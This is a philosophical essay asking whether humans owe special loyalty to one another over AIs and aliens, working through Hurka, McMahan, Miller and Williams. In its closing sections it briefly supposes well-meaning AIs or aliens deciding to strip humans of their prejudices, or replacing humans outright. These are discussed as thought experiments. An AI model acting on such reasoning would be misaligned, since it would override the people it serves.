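If shared history can unite a nation, it might unite humankind too, provided that human beings have done enough together. The eradication of smallpox is among the best examples of such a joint achievement. The disease killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century. In 1958 the Soviet deputy health minister, Viktor Zhdanov, proposed to the World Health Assembly that the world get rid of it. The World Health Organization began an intensified campaign in 1967, led by an American, Donald Henderson, and using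 large amounts of donated Soviet vaccine, while the United States and the Soviet Union were aiming nuclear missiles at each other. In India, health workers searched for cases from house to house. In 1977 Ali Maow Maalin, a hospital cook in Somalia, became the last person to catch the disease naturally. He recovered and decades later worked on the campaign against polio.

The campaign scores very low on Hurka's first measure for most pairs of people. A vaccinator in Bihar has a strong tie to the colleague who walked from village to village with her, and a Swedish taxpayer who paid a few kronor towards the campaign has a faint tie to both of them. But most pairs today are more like a shopkeeper in Lima and a student in Hanoi who, like most people now alive, were born after the last case. They benefited from the campaign without helping it, and neither has ever noticeably affected the other.

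The amount of good is enormous, but it seems plausible that it can count for much only where there is some contact, or at least some joint effort. If it could make up for any lack of contact, the shopkeeper and the student would have a strong reason to favour each other because of something other people did before they were born, which is hard to believe. Other worldwide efforts, such as the repair of the ozone layer and the growth of science, add something, and so does trade. Together these may create a real tie between two random humans, but a much weaker one than the tie between two random Danes, who vote in the same elections and pay for each other's hospitals.

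Having the same disease is not the same as suffering together. Smallpox had no animal host, so all its victims were human, but Cuitláhuac, the Aztec ruler who died in the epidemic of 1520, and Queen Mary II of England, who died of smallpox in 1694, had no history in common. Nor did humans always face the disease as a common enemy. Some used it against others, as in 1763, when British officers at Fort Pitt gave Delaware envoys blankets from a smallpox hospital.

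McMahan's two duties, fair play and gratitude, give different results here. Fair play binds those who took part in a scheme, so it doesn't bind the shopkeeper in the case of smallpox, though it may apply to other schemes she has joined. Gratitude fits her case better, because she has benefited like everyone else, but it also tends to extend beyond national borders. People in Asia and Africa were inoculating against smallpox long before Edward Jenner tested his vaccine in 1796, and much of what McMahan credits to the nation came from elsewhere. A British patient who traced her debts of gratitude back far enough would find that she owed many of them to foreigners.

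It is less clear that she owes them to humankind. A nation has institutions that act for it, and perhaps this helps make it a benefactor in its own right. Humankind has few such institutions, and someone grateful for the end of smallpox might reasonably be grateful to the vaccinators instead. If humankind does count as a benefactor, gratitude requires preserving what it has handed down, passing it on, and helping human beings because they carry it.

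Another advantage of gratitude over Hurka's account is that a duty to pass on what one received extends to future people, although it does not settle whether the heirs have to be human. Concern for humanity's future is much of the point of loyalty to humankind, and nobody has a shared history with people who do not exist yet. Hurka's account also has difficulty with newborn babies, because they have done nothing with anyone. McMahan avoids that difficulty by giving parental duties several separate sources, such as the biological tie and the parents' having caused a needy child to exist.

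### Colleagues who are not human

People can share a history with members of other species. Few would call it a mistake for a search-and-rescue worker to be loyal to a dog after they have spent eight years pulling people out of rubble together. Neither Hurka nor McMahan applied his argument to AI, but if some AIs have interests that count, a shared history could justify partiality toward them too.

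A doctor in Nairobi might run a clinic with an AI system for fifteen years. It reads the scans, argues with her about diagnoses, and works with her through two epidemics, and together they save several thousand lives. She shares a species with a fisherman in northern Norway, but on both of Hurka's measures her tie to the AI is far stronger. If fair play applies, it also favours the AI, because she has benefited from its efforts for fifteen years and hardly at all from the fisherman's. An argument meant to support loyalty to humankind therefore implies that she should favour the AI over a fellow human.

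Davis argues that partiality between colleagues covers only some goods, which would make the conclusion less sweeping. On this view, a colleague has reason to promote another's interests at work, but not to spend money on the other's athletic or home life that could have gone to other people, and even the reasons colleagues do have lapse outside their working life. The doctor might then owe the AI a fair share of the credit, or a say in how the clinic runs, without having any reason to rescue it before the fisherman. But Davis's restriction would also weaken the case for partiality towards humankind. If working together supports only partiality about the work, the smallpox campaign gives humans some reason to favour one another in public health, but not in everything else. This is less of a problem for partiality between compatriots, because their cooperation covers so much of life.

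The ties would also change over time. When AIs first arrive, they have no history with anyone, while humans have at least a thin one with each other. A billion newly made AIs would have a weaker claim to loyalty on this ground than the shopkeeper in Lima, but after fifty years of working alongside people, they might have a stronger one. The AIs that had done most for people would be the first to overcome the human advantage. Because loyalty based on shared history would favor humans only for a while, someone who thinks humanity should always come first needs a different argument.

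### Whether the contribution is the AI's own

McMahan's principle of fair play mentions voluntary cooperation, but it places the duty on the person who joins voluntarily and benefits, and the doctor did both. An obvious objection is that the AI did not really contribute, because it had no choice about working in the clinic and its developers trained it to be helpful. That lack of choice may release the AI from owing anything to the doctor, but it is much less clear why it should release the doctor from owing anything to the AI.

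Strictly requiring contributions to be voluntary would also exclude much human cooperation. Taxpayers funded the smallpox campaign because the law required them to pay. In parts of South Asia, teams sometimes vaccinated villagers by force. Onesimus, an enslaved man in Boston, helped bring inoculation to North America by telling the minister Cotton Mather how he had undergone it in Africa. Mather promoted the practice during the 1721 epidemic. Onesimus's enslavement did not reduce what Bostonians owed him. If anything they owed him more, though part of that debt was compensation for a wrong.

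The other half of the reply is stronger. Manufacturers grew most smallpox vaccine on the skin of live calves, which suffered for it. The campaign would have been very different without the calves, but they were not partners in it, because people used them and they did nothing themselves. If an AI is like a calf or a microscope in this respect, the doctor has no shared history with it, however many lives the two have saved. She might still owe it decent treatment if it can suffer, as people owed the calves.

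An AI is not in that position merely because its knowledge came from other people. It learned medicine from human writing, but the doctor also learned it from books and teachers, and Henderson did not invent the vaccine. The issue is whether the AI acts for reasons of its own in any sense that matters, and in particular whether it cares about the patients. The fact that its makers trained it to care does not settle this, since parents also bring children up to be kind, and we give the children credit for it. Unlike parents, the makers wanted a useful worker, which might be a reason to criticise them but does not show that the AI's concern is false.

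A further difficulty has no close human parallel. The doctor may call her AI colleague by one name for fifteen years while its developers replace the underlying model a dozen times. Thousands of copies may also be running at once, most of which have never dealt with her clinic. If each new model is a different individual, her long partnership was a series of short ones, and the latest colleague is almost a stranger who has read the files. Brewer-Davis's explanation raises a similar doubt. The AI has certainly influenced the doctor, but if nothing she says has any lasting effect on it, the influence goes only one way. An AI that kept its memories and changed through working with her would have a much better claim to her loyalty. Developers decide whether to build AIs like that, so they may also be deciding, without intending to, how much loyalty people will owe AIs.

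## Miller: the nation as an ethical community

A history of working together gives human strangers only a weak tie, and AIs could come to share it. The political theorist David Miller thinks associative duties require more than a common past. In his view, compatriots owe one another these duties because they belong to a community whose common life they intend to continue. He describes what such a community is like and when belonging to a group creates duties, so we can check humankind against his account point by point, though he does not do so himself.

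### What makes a nation

Miller listed five features of a nation in *In Defence of Nationality* (1993) and developed them in his book *On Nationality* (1995). Members recognise one another as belonging together. They share a history that they expect to continue, they can act as a body, and they have a homeland. They also have a public culture that distinguishes them from other peoples. *Comments on National Self-Determination* (2003), a set of lecture notes on the book, explains that this culture may include little more than political principles and social norms, which leaves room for many religions and ways of life.

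A group can have several of these features without being a nation. In *Nationalism*, his 2025 entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Miller suggests that the Amish have shared memories and a will to go on living together, yet are not a nation. Members of a nation must also believe that something politically relevant distinguishes them from their neighbours, and the belief can't be wholly false. They must want to govern themselves, but that isn't enough. Texans would not become a nation just because a large majority of them declared for independence.

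Bernard Yack, another political theorist, defines a nation by its shared cultural heritage. He describes an American in Paris who knows more French history than some natives and speaks purer French. In *Comments on Bernard Yack, Nationalism and the Moral Psychology of Community*, Miller asks why she isn't French, since she seems to have the heritage. He answers that she has no part in a collective commitment to protect it and carry it forward. If she took French citizenship to protest against Qataris buying up Impressionist paintings, she would be well on the way to becoming French.

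For Miller, a nation can change its heritage while carrying it forward. In *Nationality and Cultural Pluralism*, he says that established institutions should have only the authority that a cookery book has for an aspiring chef, who starts from its recipes and experiments. His examples of such change elsewhere include the South African anthem adopted after apartheid, which joins an Afrikaans anthem to a Xhosa hymn and switches between five languages.

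### When belonging creates duties

In *Reasonable partiality towards compatriots* (2005), Miller argues that an attachment creates special duties when it has intrinsic value, when the duties are integral to it, and when it does not rest on injustice. Merely sharing a trait, such as being born on a Tuesday, creates no such duties. Friendship meets all three conditions. Having friends makes a person's life better even if she never profits from them, and someone who would not help a friend in trouble is hardly a friend. A criminal gang fails the third condition, however loyal its members are, because it exists to wrong other people.

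Miller thinks that belonging to a nation has intrinsic value because it gives people "the opportunity to place their individual lives in the context of a collective project". They inherit the project from earlier generations and can help decide its future. He ranks national membership alongside family life and creative work. Benefits of the kind Hurka counted, such as public health care, have only instrumental value for Miller. The intrinsic value lies in taking an active part in the community that produces them.

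Miller distinguishes fellow nationals from fellow citizens to show that duties are integral to nationality. Citizens owe one another reciprocity, so each pays taxes because the others do. Reciprocity alone might lead each citizen to expect back roughly what she put in. Miller thinks people who also see themselves as members of one nation will accept a looser arrangement, in which the better-off support those in need.

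Miller distinguishes relationships that are unjust by their nature, such as those within the Ku Klux Klan, from those whose members can act unjustly but need not, such as families. He puts nations with families. Some critics would put them with the Klan, because nations always claim a right to keep outsiders from the resources of their territory, even outsiders who suffer severely as a result. Miller replies that these critics assume a particular theory of global justice, when the question is whether nations may put their members first. The reply is fair, but he can't assume the opposite theory either.

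### What compatriots still owe outsiders

Miller combines national partiality with a duty to respect everyone's human rights, which he divides into four duties. People must not violate anyone's basic rights themselves. They must also secure the basic rights of those they are responsible for, prevent other parties from violating rights, and step in when the people responsible have failed to act. The first duty requires strict impartiality, so a country may not violate the basic rights of foreigners even to gain large benefits for its own people. The other three leave room to favour compatriots, and the last is comparatively weak.

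For example, a country may have a limited supply of vaccine during a pandemic. Miller's encyclopedia entry defends vaccinating all the country's own people who are at serious risk before sending any doses abroad, even if some foreigners are in greater danger.

Brooks, in *Remedial Responsibilities Beyond Nations*, sees little difference here between Miller and the cosmopolitan Thomas Pogge. Pogge accepts that living together in a political community can increase what people owe one another, but holds that it can't decrease what they owe foreigners. Miller can accept that wording too. They could still disagree about who should get vaccines when there aren't enough for everyone. Whether giving a dose to a compatriot instead of a foreigner at higher risk decreases what people owe the foreigner depends on what they already owed her.

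### Families and nations

Brighouse and Swift, in *Legitimate partiality, parents and patriots*, think the nationalists' comparison of the nation to a family fails in two ways. They ask what a kind of relationship distinctively contributes to people's lives, and what partiality people must show to have it. Children are born helpless and benefit from knowing that particular adults have the task of looking after them, and the adults benefit from having that task. Nobody could play this role while treating all children alike. Parents and children also love one another, and help can be worth more from someone who loves you. Compatriots do not have this kind of responsibility for one another, and most have never met.

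Brighouse and Swift also doubt that the benefits Miller describes come from shared nationality. People can shape a common future through politics because they are fellow citizens, whether or not they see themselves as one people. Even if national life is valuable, it is equally valuable to everyone. A Dane might wonder why she should pay for Danish national life when the same money could help Malians enjoy theirs.

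Miller answers the point about love in *A Response to Miller on Nationality and Global Equality*, where he replies to the philosopher Nils Holtug, who had said it would be obscene to ask two children their nationality before deciding which to rescue. Miller agrees it would be bizarre to save a Swede because you both like pickled herring and IKEA furniture. But he thinks having a nationality means being committed to a group of people and expecting commitment in return. On this view, one Swede pulls another out of the water first because he would expect her to do the same for him.

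People can have this expectation of compatriots they will never meet. Miller distinguishes an imaginary community, whose members wrongly believe they have something in common, from an imagined one, whose members do have things in common that schools and other institutions help keep alive. The cover of *On Nationality* shows children in Alsace in 1918 learning to think of France, not Germany, as their homeland.

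Miller is less convincing about the political benefits. He tells Holtug that the support national identity gives to democracy and social justice is enough to justify sustaining it. That is an instrumental benefit, but his own condition requires belonging to be valuable in itself. He also acknowledges in his encyclopedia entry that the evidence is mixed on whether national identity increases trust and support for redistribution. According to the lecture notes, a person can trust Norwegians without feeling solidarity with them.

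So the case for intrinsic value depends on the claim that sharing in an inherited project makes a life better. That claim seems true of many people, but it doesn't give the Dane a reason to support her own nation's project instead of the Malians'.

### Humankind as a nation

Brighouse and Swift briefly wonder whether the "particular territory" in Miller's definition could be the Earth, and whether the members' distinct traits could be those of human beings. The Earth is a plausible homeland. Nations defend their claims to land by citing the labour generations have put into it and what it means to them, and human beings have terraced hillsides in Luzon, drained much of the Dutch coast, and buried their dead on every inhabited continent. But a nation's homeland normally has other homelands next to it, whereas humans share theirs with all the other animals, and AIs would have no homeland elsewhere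 to return to.

Humankind also has a long history, but age alone doesn't make a history national. The encyclopedia entry follows John Stuart Mill, who thought a people's strongest bond was collective pride and humiliation over the same past incidents. Few events have had that effect on everyone. The first astronauts on the moon left a plaque saying they came in peace for all mankind, but they also planted an American flag. Still, every nation has had to choose which events to remember, and humankind has many it could choose.

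Mutual recognition is harder to judge. People nearly everywhere know that other people are human, but slave traders knew this about their captives and did not treat them as fellow members of any community. But humans may already have something like the expectation that Miller attributes to Swedes. Most people would expect a stranger to rescue them from a burning building before rescuing a computer. They may expect this only because they think the computer has nothing to lose. It would be more revealing to know what they would expect if the computer had interests that also counted.

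Humankind has done little as a body. Governments worked together to end smallpox and repair the ozone layer, but as separate states free to refuse. People are used to obeying national laws they voted against, but humankind has no comparable way of making decisions.

Humankind also lacks a public culture. Someone might suggest that the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no state voted against in 1948, provides one. In *The Coherence of Liberal Nationalism*, Miller argues that values such as free speech and democracy can't define a nation, because liberal societies all hold nearly the same ones. Humankind has no neighbours with similar values for now, but AIs might endorse the Declaration as readily as people do.

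A more distinctive candidate is what Miller calls the "human form of life", which he uses to explain the needs all people share. He thinks people immediately recognise the seven ages of man in Shakespeare's *As You Like It* from their own experience, and an AI would not grow old in that way. Yet ageing is more like a shared taste for pickled herring than a national commitment, because humans did not undertake it together.

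So most people relate to the human heritage roughly as the American in Paris relates to the French one. They know parts of it and may love it, but they don't share in a common effort to protect it. There have been exceptions, as in the 1960s, when the Aswan High Dam was going to flood the temples of Abu Simbel and dozens of countries helped pay for engineers to cut them up and rebuild them on higher ground.

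### Value and duty among human beings

Humankind might meet Miller's three conditions without being a nation. Brooks argues that the Catholic Church meets them, because Catholics in many countries value their membership and recognise responsibilities to one another. He thinks academic philosophers may meet them too, since they referee one another's papers without pay. If he is right, a group can meet the conditions even if it crosses national borders and has no territory for its members to live in.

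One sign that a relationship has intrinsic value is that people would suffer a real loss by living apart from the others in it. Suppose kind and clever AIs bring up a girl on a remote island, and she never meets another human. Most people would think she had missed something, however happy she was, though a single village could have given her most of it.

A different case would show the value of belonging to humankind more clearly. Suppose a plant breeder in that village has spent her life improving a variety of wheat, and AIs then peacefully replace everyone beyond the next valley. She keeps her family and friends, but it seems plausible that she has still lost something, because she had thought of her work as part of a long human effort that has now nearly ended. Being part of such an effort is close to the good that Miller finds in nations, though most people have much less say in humanity's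 future than in their country's.

Humankind does worse on the condition that duties be integral to the relationship. A man who never does anything for other people is a bad neighbour, but he is still human, because membership of a species is biological. A ship's captain must go to the aid of anyone in distress at sea, whatever flag they sail under. This seems to be a duty to anyone in danger, which would presumably include a shipwrecked Martian, so it may not be evidence of a duty between fellow humans.

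An associative duty would be one that the captain owed to a human but not to a Martian in the same trouble. The answers in *Humans First* do not show whether people believe in such a duty, because they may instead reflect a belief that humans have higher status.

### Animals, AIs and the condition about injustice

Critics may say that humankind fails Miller's condition about injustice because human solidarity has rested on mistreating animals. Defenders of slavery in the American South claimed that it made all white men equals, since even the poorest ranked above every slave, but that kind of equality depended on slavery. Similarly, people often affirm the dignity of every human being by saying that nobody should be treated like an animal, which suggests that animals may be treated that way.

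Under Miller's distinction, critics of human solidarity would have to show that people could not value one another as fellow humans without injustice to animals. It is not enough that humans have done animals a great deal of harm, or that solidarity may have made the harm easier to ignore. Humankind could close every slaughterhouse and still have its history, homeland and future, whereas the Klan would have no purpose left if it gave up white supremacy. The career of the English reformer Henry Salt also suggests that people can value one another without this injustice. The Humanitarian League, which he helped to found in 1891, campaigned against flogging and the death penalty as well as blood sports and experiments on animals.

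The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Justice* makes the related point that nations can give animals a moral status in their norms without counting them as members. Even so, passing Miller's test would not make every benefit that humans share legitimate. Brighouse and Swift suggest that people who hold more than their just share may have to give up the surplus before spending any of it on those close to them. Similarly, if cheap meat depends on wronging animals, humans can't defend it on the grounds that they divide it fairly.

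Human solidarity might come to depend, in a stronger sense, on how humans treat AIs, because humankind has so little public culture yet. Suppose that some AIs have interests that count, and that the first thing humans did together on a large scale was to live off their forced labour. Pride in being human might then mean pride in being a master, and humankind would have become more like the Klan. Uniting in self-defence against AIs that threatened humans would not be unjust, though humans could still treat harmless AIs unjustly in the process.

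Miller's warning about assuming a theory of justice applies both to people who assume that any preference for humans wrongs AIs and to people who assume that humans owe AIs nothing. Both groups have already decided whether humankind passes the test of justice.

Miller's limits would presumably forbid humans to violate the basic rights of such AIs, while leaving some room to favour humans when giving aid. But he bases basic rights on the needs of a human life. When Holtug imagined a vitamin that let people live for 400 years, Miller replied that such lives would differ so much from ours that we might have to rethink what people need. A being that can be copied or paused differs from us far more, so someone would have to work out what AIs need before these limits could protect them.

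### What humankind would need

Miller would probably doubt that humankind could acquire the features it lacks. In *Citizenship and National Identity*, he argues that people need a shared national identity to motivate them to work together for justice, and that attempts to create transnational citizenship, in Europe or elsewhere, are therefore misguided. Føllesdal, in *The Future Soul of Europe*, is not convinced that nationality is the only source of the necessary trust, and calls Miller's pessimism about the European Union premature. The lecture notes point out that institutions can create an identity, and that people with no history of common loyalty can come to trust one another by working on joint projects. If so, people would not need to feel like one community before setting up institutions for all of humankind.

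Those institutions would have to last, and ordinary people would need some part in them. For example, governments might set up a body to decide which AI systems developers may build, and obey it even when outvoted. After several decades, people might argue about its decisions as they do about those of their own parliaments, and children might learn its history at school. Humankind would then have a record of common action and perhaps the beginnings of a public culture. People who shared the body's costs and had a say in its decisions might also come to see duties to one another as part of belonging to it.

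None of this would require a world state, since Miller thinks that even a nation can govern itself without its own state. But a treaty that lapsed once the danger had passed would not be enough. Later generations could admire the episode as part of human history, as the American in Paris admires the French past, but they would not be jointly committed to carrying anything on.

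## Williams: loyalty to the human species as an ethical idea

In Miller's account, compatriots owe one another special duties because they maintain a common life, and humankind has little of that so far. The English philosopher Bernard Williams thought that people were already loyal to their species, without shared institutions. His essay *The Human Prejudice*, published in 2006, three years after his death, is mostly about animals and does not mention AI. But Williams ends it by imagining visitors from another planet who may be wiser than we are, and asks whether human beings should side with them or with one another.

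### Importance to the universe and importance to us

Renaissance writers who followed Petrarch celebrated human beings as the most perfect creatures, while Luther thought them hideously fallen. Williams points out that both assumed that God, or the universe, took a special interest in what human beings were like. He suspects that Bertrand Russell made the same assumption in writing about how brief and tiny human life is, because human life can rank low on a cosmic scale only if there is such a scale. The philosopher Frank Ramsey said he was less impressed by the size of the universe than some of his friends were.

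Williams denies that there is a cosmic scale of importance on which human lives could rank high or low. They matter a great deal to human beings, and ours is the only point of view there is unless we meet other creatures whose opinion we could respect. So a firefighter can rescue people before dogs because people are more important to us, without claiming that they are more important in any absolute sense.

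Williams uses the same argument against his opponents. Peter Singer, the Australian philosopher best known for his work on animals, calls the preference for humans speciesism, on the model of racism. He thinks killing a person is especially serious because of capacities such as self-awareness and rationality, not because of her species, and that we should look for those capacities in each individual. Williams asks why these capacities should count when being human does not. If they count because we value them, being human should count too, because we also value human beings. If the world is better for containing them, no matter who is judging, Singer's view relies on the cosmic scale again. A farmer who sprays her beans against aphids would find it hard to prove that human flourishing is better than insect flourishing independently of anyone's point of view, but she doesn't need to, because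 she is growing food for people.

Utilitarians, who judge actions by how much well-being and suffering they produce, may appeal instead to an ideal observer, an imaginary figure who knows of every creature's suffering and is equally moved by all of it. Williams thinks that being in this position even for a few seconds would be a nightmare, and that anyone who acted on the experience would annihilate the planet to stop the suffering. In *A Sensible Speciesism?*, a defence of Williams, Grau (2016) quotes Singer's objection that such an observer would also take in the world's happiness. Grau answers with a scene from *The Brothers Karamazov* in which Alyosha says he would not make everyone else happy if it meant torturing one child to death. Grau suspects that nobody sane and decent who felt all the world's pain would find that its pleasures made up for it.

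That may be true of what a person could bear, but it doesn't discredit impartial judgement. A nurse couldn't do her job if she felt every pain in her emergency department, but she can decide whom to treat first without favouring anyone. Williams is more convincing when he says that concern for animals is itself a human disposition, as the word "humane" suggests. People can extend their sympathies a long way, but they have to start from what they already care about.

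### "It's a human being"

When people hear that human beings are in a burning building, they send all the help they can without asking anything else about them. Williams takes this to show that "it's a human being" is a reason by itself. Critics answer that a racist treats "he's white" as a reason in the same way.

Williams replies that many racists and sexists discriminated without offering any defence. When challenged, few thought it enough to say "she's a woman". They said that women were too weak-minded to vote. That was at least the right sort of reason, but it was false, and it suited people who already had the vote. But human beings openly profess their preference for one another, as when they talk about human rights, and no such excuse seems to lie behind it. They could point to language or technology, but it is hard to see how these abilities explain why people eat pigs and not each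 other.

Williams admits that this may only show how deep the prejudice goes. Only a few reformers have ever made humans justify it, and they were human themselves. But he sees another difference from racism. A white man who thinks the only question is how "we" should treat "them" is already prejudiced, because the people he calls "them" can speak for themselves and may have views about how to treat him. Pigs and chimpanzees will never do that, so the only question with animals is how humans should treat them.

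This second difference would not protect a preference for humans over AIs. Language models already argue with people and ask them for reasons. If some of them turn out to have interests too, people who discussed only how to treat them would be making the white man's mistake. Williams says much the same about intelligent aliens, arguing that anyone who thought their arrival raised only the question of how to treat them would have badly underestimated the problem.

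### The visitors

The aliens Williams imagines are technologically advanced, live by rules they understand, and can to some extent talk to us. If they have come to destroy us, as in the film *Independence Day*, he finds the case fairly easy, since people will defend themselves and need not debate anyone's rights first. The case is also easy if they have come to help in ways we recognise as help.

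Williams then imagines that the aliens are kind but revolting. Their faces seethe with what look like worms, and they want to live closely with us. A philosopher might remind us that their kindness matters morally and their looks do not. But Williams asks what would follow if they also wanted, in their gentle way, to make the world more disgusting, and if nobody could get used to them. He doesn't settle the case, though he later suggests that two species might agree about morality and still be unable to share a life.

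The next alien visitors are moderately good-looking, benevolent and reasonable, and they have run peaceful societies much more successfully than we have. Long experience has taught them that too much cultural independence, or too much self-assertion by a species, makes a society unstable. So they propose to rid us, painlessly, of our prejudices and of as much of our culture as necessary. Williams asks whether opponents of speciesism would want us to join them on principle, and not just because we could not beat them.

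Of Williams's visitors, the managers most resemble the capable, well-meaning AIs that some people hope for. AIs that ran courts and settled quarrels between states better than people do might also come to think that certain human loyalties were causing most of the trouble.

### Collaborators and resisters

Williams expects the managers' offer to split humanity. He calls the people who would accept it collaborators, and thinks utilitarians would be among them. The resisters would organise under slogans such as "Stand up for human beings". He compares them to a people, such as the Basques, defending its identity against a larger group that wants to absorb it. The ethical concept is loyalty to one's people in the Basque case and loyalty to one's species in the case of the aliens; "Basque" and "human being" are not themselves ethical concepts.

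Williams's main claim is that we already have the concept of loyalty to our species. We use it whenever we give someone special consideration because she is human, and we never spell it out because no other creature we know can be moved by loyalty to its own species. He notes one large difference from the Basque case, which is that humans and aliens could not merge through marriage, whereas peoples often do.

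Williams does not claim that such loyalty is always good. Group loyalties often come with bullying rhetoric, lies and violence, and he thinks opponents of speciesism are often right about particular ways people treat animals. He notices that many people approve of group loyalty in subordinate groups but not in dominant ones, though he does not try to explain why.

Williams makes his largest concession about principles that humans and aliens might share. Collaborators have to use arguments that other humans can follow, but these need not be arguments that only humans can follow, just as a Basque who favours assimilation need not argue from Basque tradition. They could appeal to principles that any rational being would accept, though these might not settle how two very different species could live together, and the best arrangement might be a non-aggression pact. But Williams says that if the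 species are going to live together, and the aliens know from experience that tolerating human prejudices leads to injustice, then the collaborators must be right.

Williams then has the aliens, still fair-minded and farsighted, conclude that our prejudices are beyond reform and that this part of the universe will never improve until we are gone. He does not say that the collaborators would have to agree, but he doesn't see how they could be sure that any reluctance they felt was not one more self-serving prejudice. At this point, he thinks, the only question left is "Which side are you on?" He warns that people who try to justify every human attachment to a higher authority will end up deceiving themselves or hating humanity.

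In the reply that Grau quotes, Singer calls it far-fetched that a fair and well-informed judge would ever decide to remove us. But he says that if removing us really were the only way to avoid much greater injustice and misery, the courageous answer would be "I'm on the side that does what is right". The bioethicist Julian Savulescu, another critic of the essay, says that people could still resist out of self-interest. Grau objects that this changes the subject, because Williams was asking whether someone who believes in universal principles could morally justify resisting.

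Williams and Singer both make the choice look starker than it is. Principles that any rational being could accept need not be utilitarian. They might forbid anyone, however wise, to kill billions of innocent people or remake their minds without consent. A human resisting the aliens could appeal to these principles without mentioning her species, so the horror that most readers feel at the aliens' plan is weak evidence of loyalty to humankind.

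A milder plan would be a better test. Suppose the aliens offer everyone alive a long and comfortable life if people stop having children, and promise to take good care of the planet afterwards. They will go ahead only if everybody freely agrees. A woman who never wanted children would benefit from the offer, and it violates nobody's rights. If she still refuses because she wants there to be people in a thousand years, she shows something much closer to the loyalty Williams had in mind.

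### Whether a racist could say the same

Savulescu's essay on Williams, subtitled "What Do We Owe the Gods?", argues that we may owe a good deal to beings more advanced than ourselves. He rejects Williams's contrast between racism and the preference for humans. Racists have offered excuses, but a racist could instead say that "he's white" is a reason that needs no further justification, and he would still be a racist. In *Bio-Conservatism, Partiality, and The Human Nature Objection to Enhancement*, Savulescu, Jonathan Pugh and Guy Kahane also explain why the human preference seems different. As far as we know, only human beings can understand the reason "it's a human being", and they are the ones it favours, so they have never needed an excuse for it, whereas racists needed one because their victims could object.

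Grau replies that Williams was describing how people actually think, not what racists would say in every possible world, and that a contingent fact about people can still be a deep one. This is a fair reading of Williams, but it doesn't answer the objection. If the racist who offers no excuses is wrong, something other than excuses makes him wrong, and it might also count against those who defend loyalty to the human species.

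Savulescu also calls species membership arbitrary. He says that being human comes down to having certain chromosomes or being able to interbreed with certain animals, and that neither matters in itself. He imagines us discovering that half the people on Earth are made of silicon rather than carbon. We probably would not be very bothered, and he concludes that species never mattered to us. Grau thinks this shows only that the biologist's concept of a species never mattered to us. For Grau, what matters is the everyday concept of the kind we belong to, which is much older than genetics and would include our silicon neighbours.

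Grau illustrates the importance of this everyday concept with the American philosopher Cora Diamond's example that we don't eat our dead. A corpse can't reason or feel, so Singer's list of capacities can't easily explain the custom. McMahan, who thinks the capacities are what count, answers that the custom may be what needs revising. In *Bernard Williams on the Human Prejudice*, Diamond (2018) holds that McMahan and Singer have both misunderstood Williams's essay, which she connects to his wider criticism of moral theory. Williams complained elsewhere that philosophers too often tell people they have no right to a way of thinking, when they could show people that they do.

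The appeal to everyday concepts cannot by itself distinguish humanity from race. Everyday ideas of race were also full of values, and white people in the American South built much of ordinary life on them. Diamond's example is more helpful than the general point, because nobody is worse off when a family buries its grandmother instead of eating her, whereas racial customs existed largely to oppress other people. But loyalty to humankind can also harm others, as when a rescuer with one seat left in the boat favours a human and so denies someone else a place.

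### What the coherence of the idea leaves open

Williams rightly calls the idea of an ethical loyalty to one's species "entirely coherent". A person can put human beings first without supposing that they matter more from a cosmic point of view. But a coherent loyalty does not justify everything done in its name. We can understand the loyalty of the armed Basque separatist group ETA, for example, without thinking that it justified any of the more than 800 killings the group carried out. Williams himself says that there is room for ethical argument about the value of any such loyalty.

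Williams hints at a test. Because there is no higher authority to appeal to, people have to examine their attachments from the inside. Racism fails this test because its excuses were false and helped to keep an unjust system going. Loyalty to humankind does better, since a man who learns that evolution made him fond of human faces needn't care less about people, just as a mother needn't love her son less after reading about hormones. Some claims made on humanity's behalf do worse, such as the belief that animals hardly feel pain, which has been convenient for people who eat them. If some AIs had interests, the belief that no machine could have them would be just as convenient.

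A racist who believes nothing false about anyone and simply prefers his own race would also pass Williams's test. The natural reply to him is that the people he neglects have claims as good as those of the people he helps. Aliens could say the same to us, and perhaps some AIs could too. Williams has shown that loyalty to humankind need not rest on a mistake about the universe, and that critics can't dismiss it just because we can't give further reasons for it, since at some point they can't give further reasons for their own views either. But whether this loyalty is justified depends partly on what is good about the tie between human beings, and he says very little about that.

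### Keeping what already exists

Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016), in *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*, try to say more. They discuss using drugs, genetic engineering and other technology to raise people's abilities, perhaps so far that those people would no longer be human. Opponents, often called bioconservatives, say that this would destroy something valuable in human nature, but they have struggled to explain why traits that evolution produced blindly should be valuable in themselves. Pugh and colleagues look for a better argument on their behalf, although Savulescu has argued elsewhere that people may have to enhance themselves morally to avoid destroying the world.

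The argument begins with the political philosopher G. A. Cohen, who defended a bias towards keeping valuable things that already exist, even when something better could replace them. Suppose we could build a finer pyramid at Giza, but only by demolishing the Great Pyramid. Someone with Cohen's bias would have a reason to leave the old one alone, because it is valuable and already exists. Cohen called this particular valuing. He distinguished it from personal valuing, as when a family keeps a battered dining table that nobody else would want because of the conversations they have had around it.

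Cohen thought that both attitudes fit human beings. He would not have wanted geneticists to eliminate even envy, partly because our faults are part of what makes us the creatures we cherish. One reason to keep human beings is that they are valuable and already here. This reason is agent-neutral, so a Martian could share it, as a tourist can care about the pyramid. Another reason is that "they are us", which is agent-relative, so a Martian could not share it. Cohen did not apply his view to AI, but it would give people a reason to resist successionism even if AIs would be better than we are. He allowed that enough new value could justify a replacement, though he thought we should still mourn what we had lost.

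Pugh and colleagues accept the spirit of this but want more support for it, because racists also say "they are us". They doubt that Williams's example of the fire provides that support. If everyone in the building were permanently unconscious, they say, it would be much less obvious that we should send all the help we can. The original case moves us because those inside are persons, beings with capacities such as self-awareness. They think that if we had to choose between a permanently unconscious human and a benevolent extraterrestrial who is a person, we must save the extraterrestrial. If both are persons and only one is human, it seems permissible to save the human, and in that case the reason must be partiality.

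To justify that partiality, they extend Hurka's idea of a shared history. They say that only human beings have shared in the history through which people developed the capacities that set them apart from other animals. In the later paper they add that humanity has produced science, art and a great deal of welfare, and that most people think this outweighs its evils. They also suggest that a person's life would lose some of its meaning if she could not see it as part of a common human enterprise that includes people she will never meet.

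Humans do share a history, but it is mostly one of descent. A woman in Peru and a man in Norway are very distant cousins who inherited their capacities from the same remote ancestors. That doesn't mean they have done anything together, whereas Hurka's two doctors had reason to favour each other because they had done good together. Pugh and colleagues concede that their account needs more defence. They think it significant that the philosophers John Cottingham and Samuel Scheffler, whose work on partiality they draw on, doubt that partiality for humanity makes sense. They say that if these sceptics are right, such partiality may be speciesism after all.

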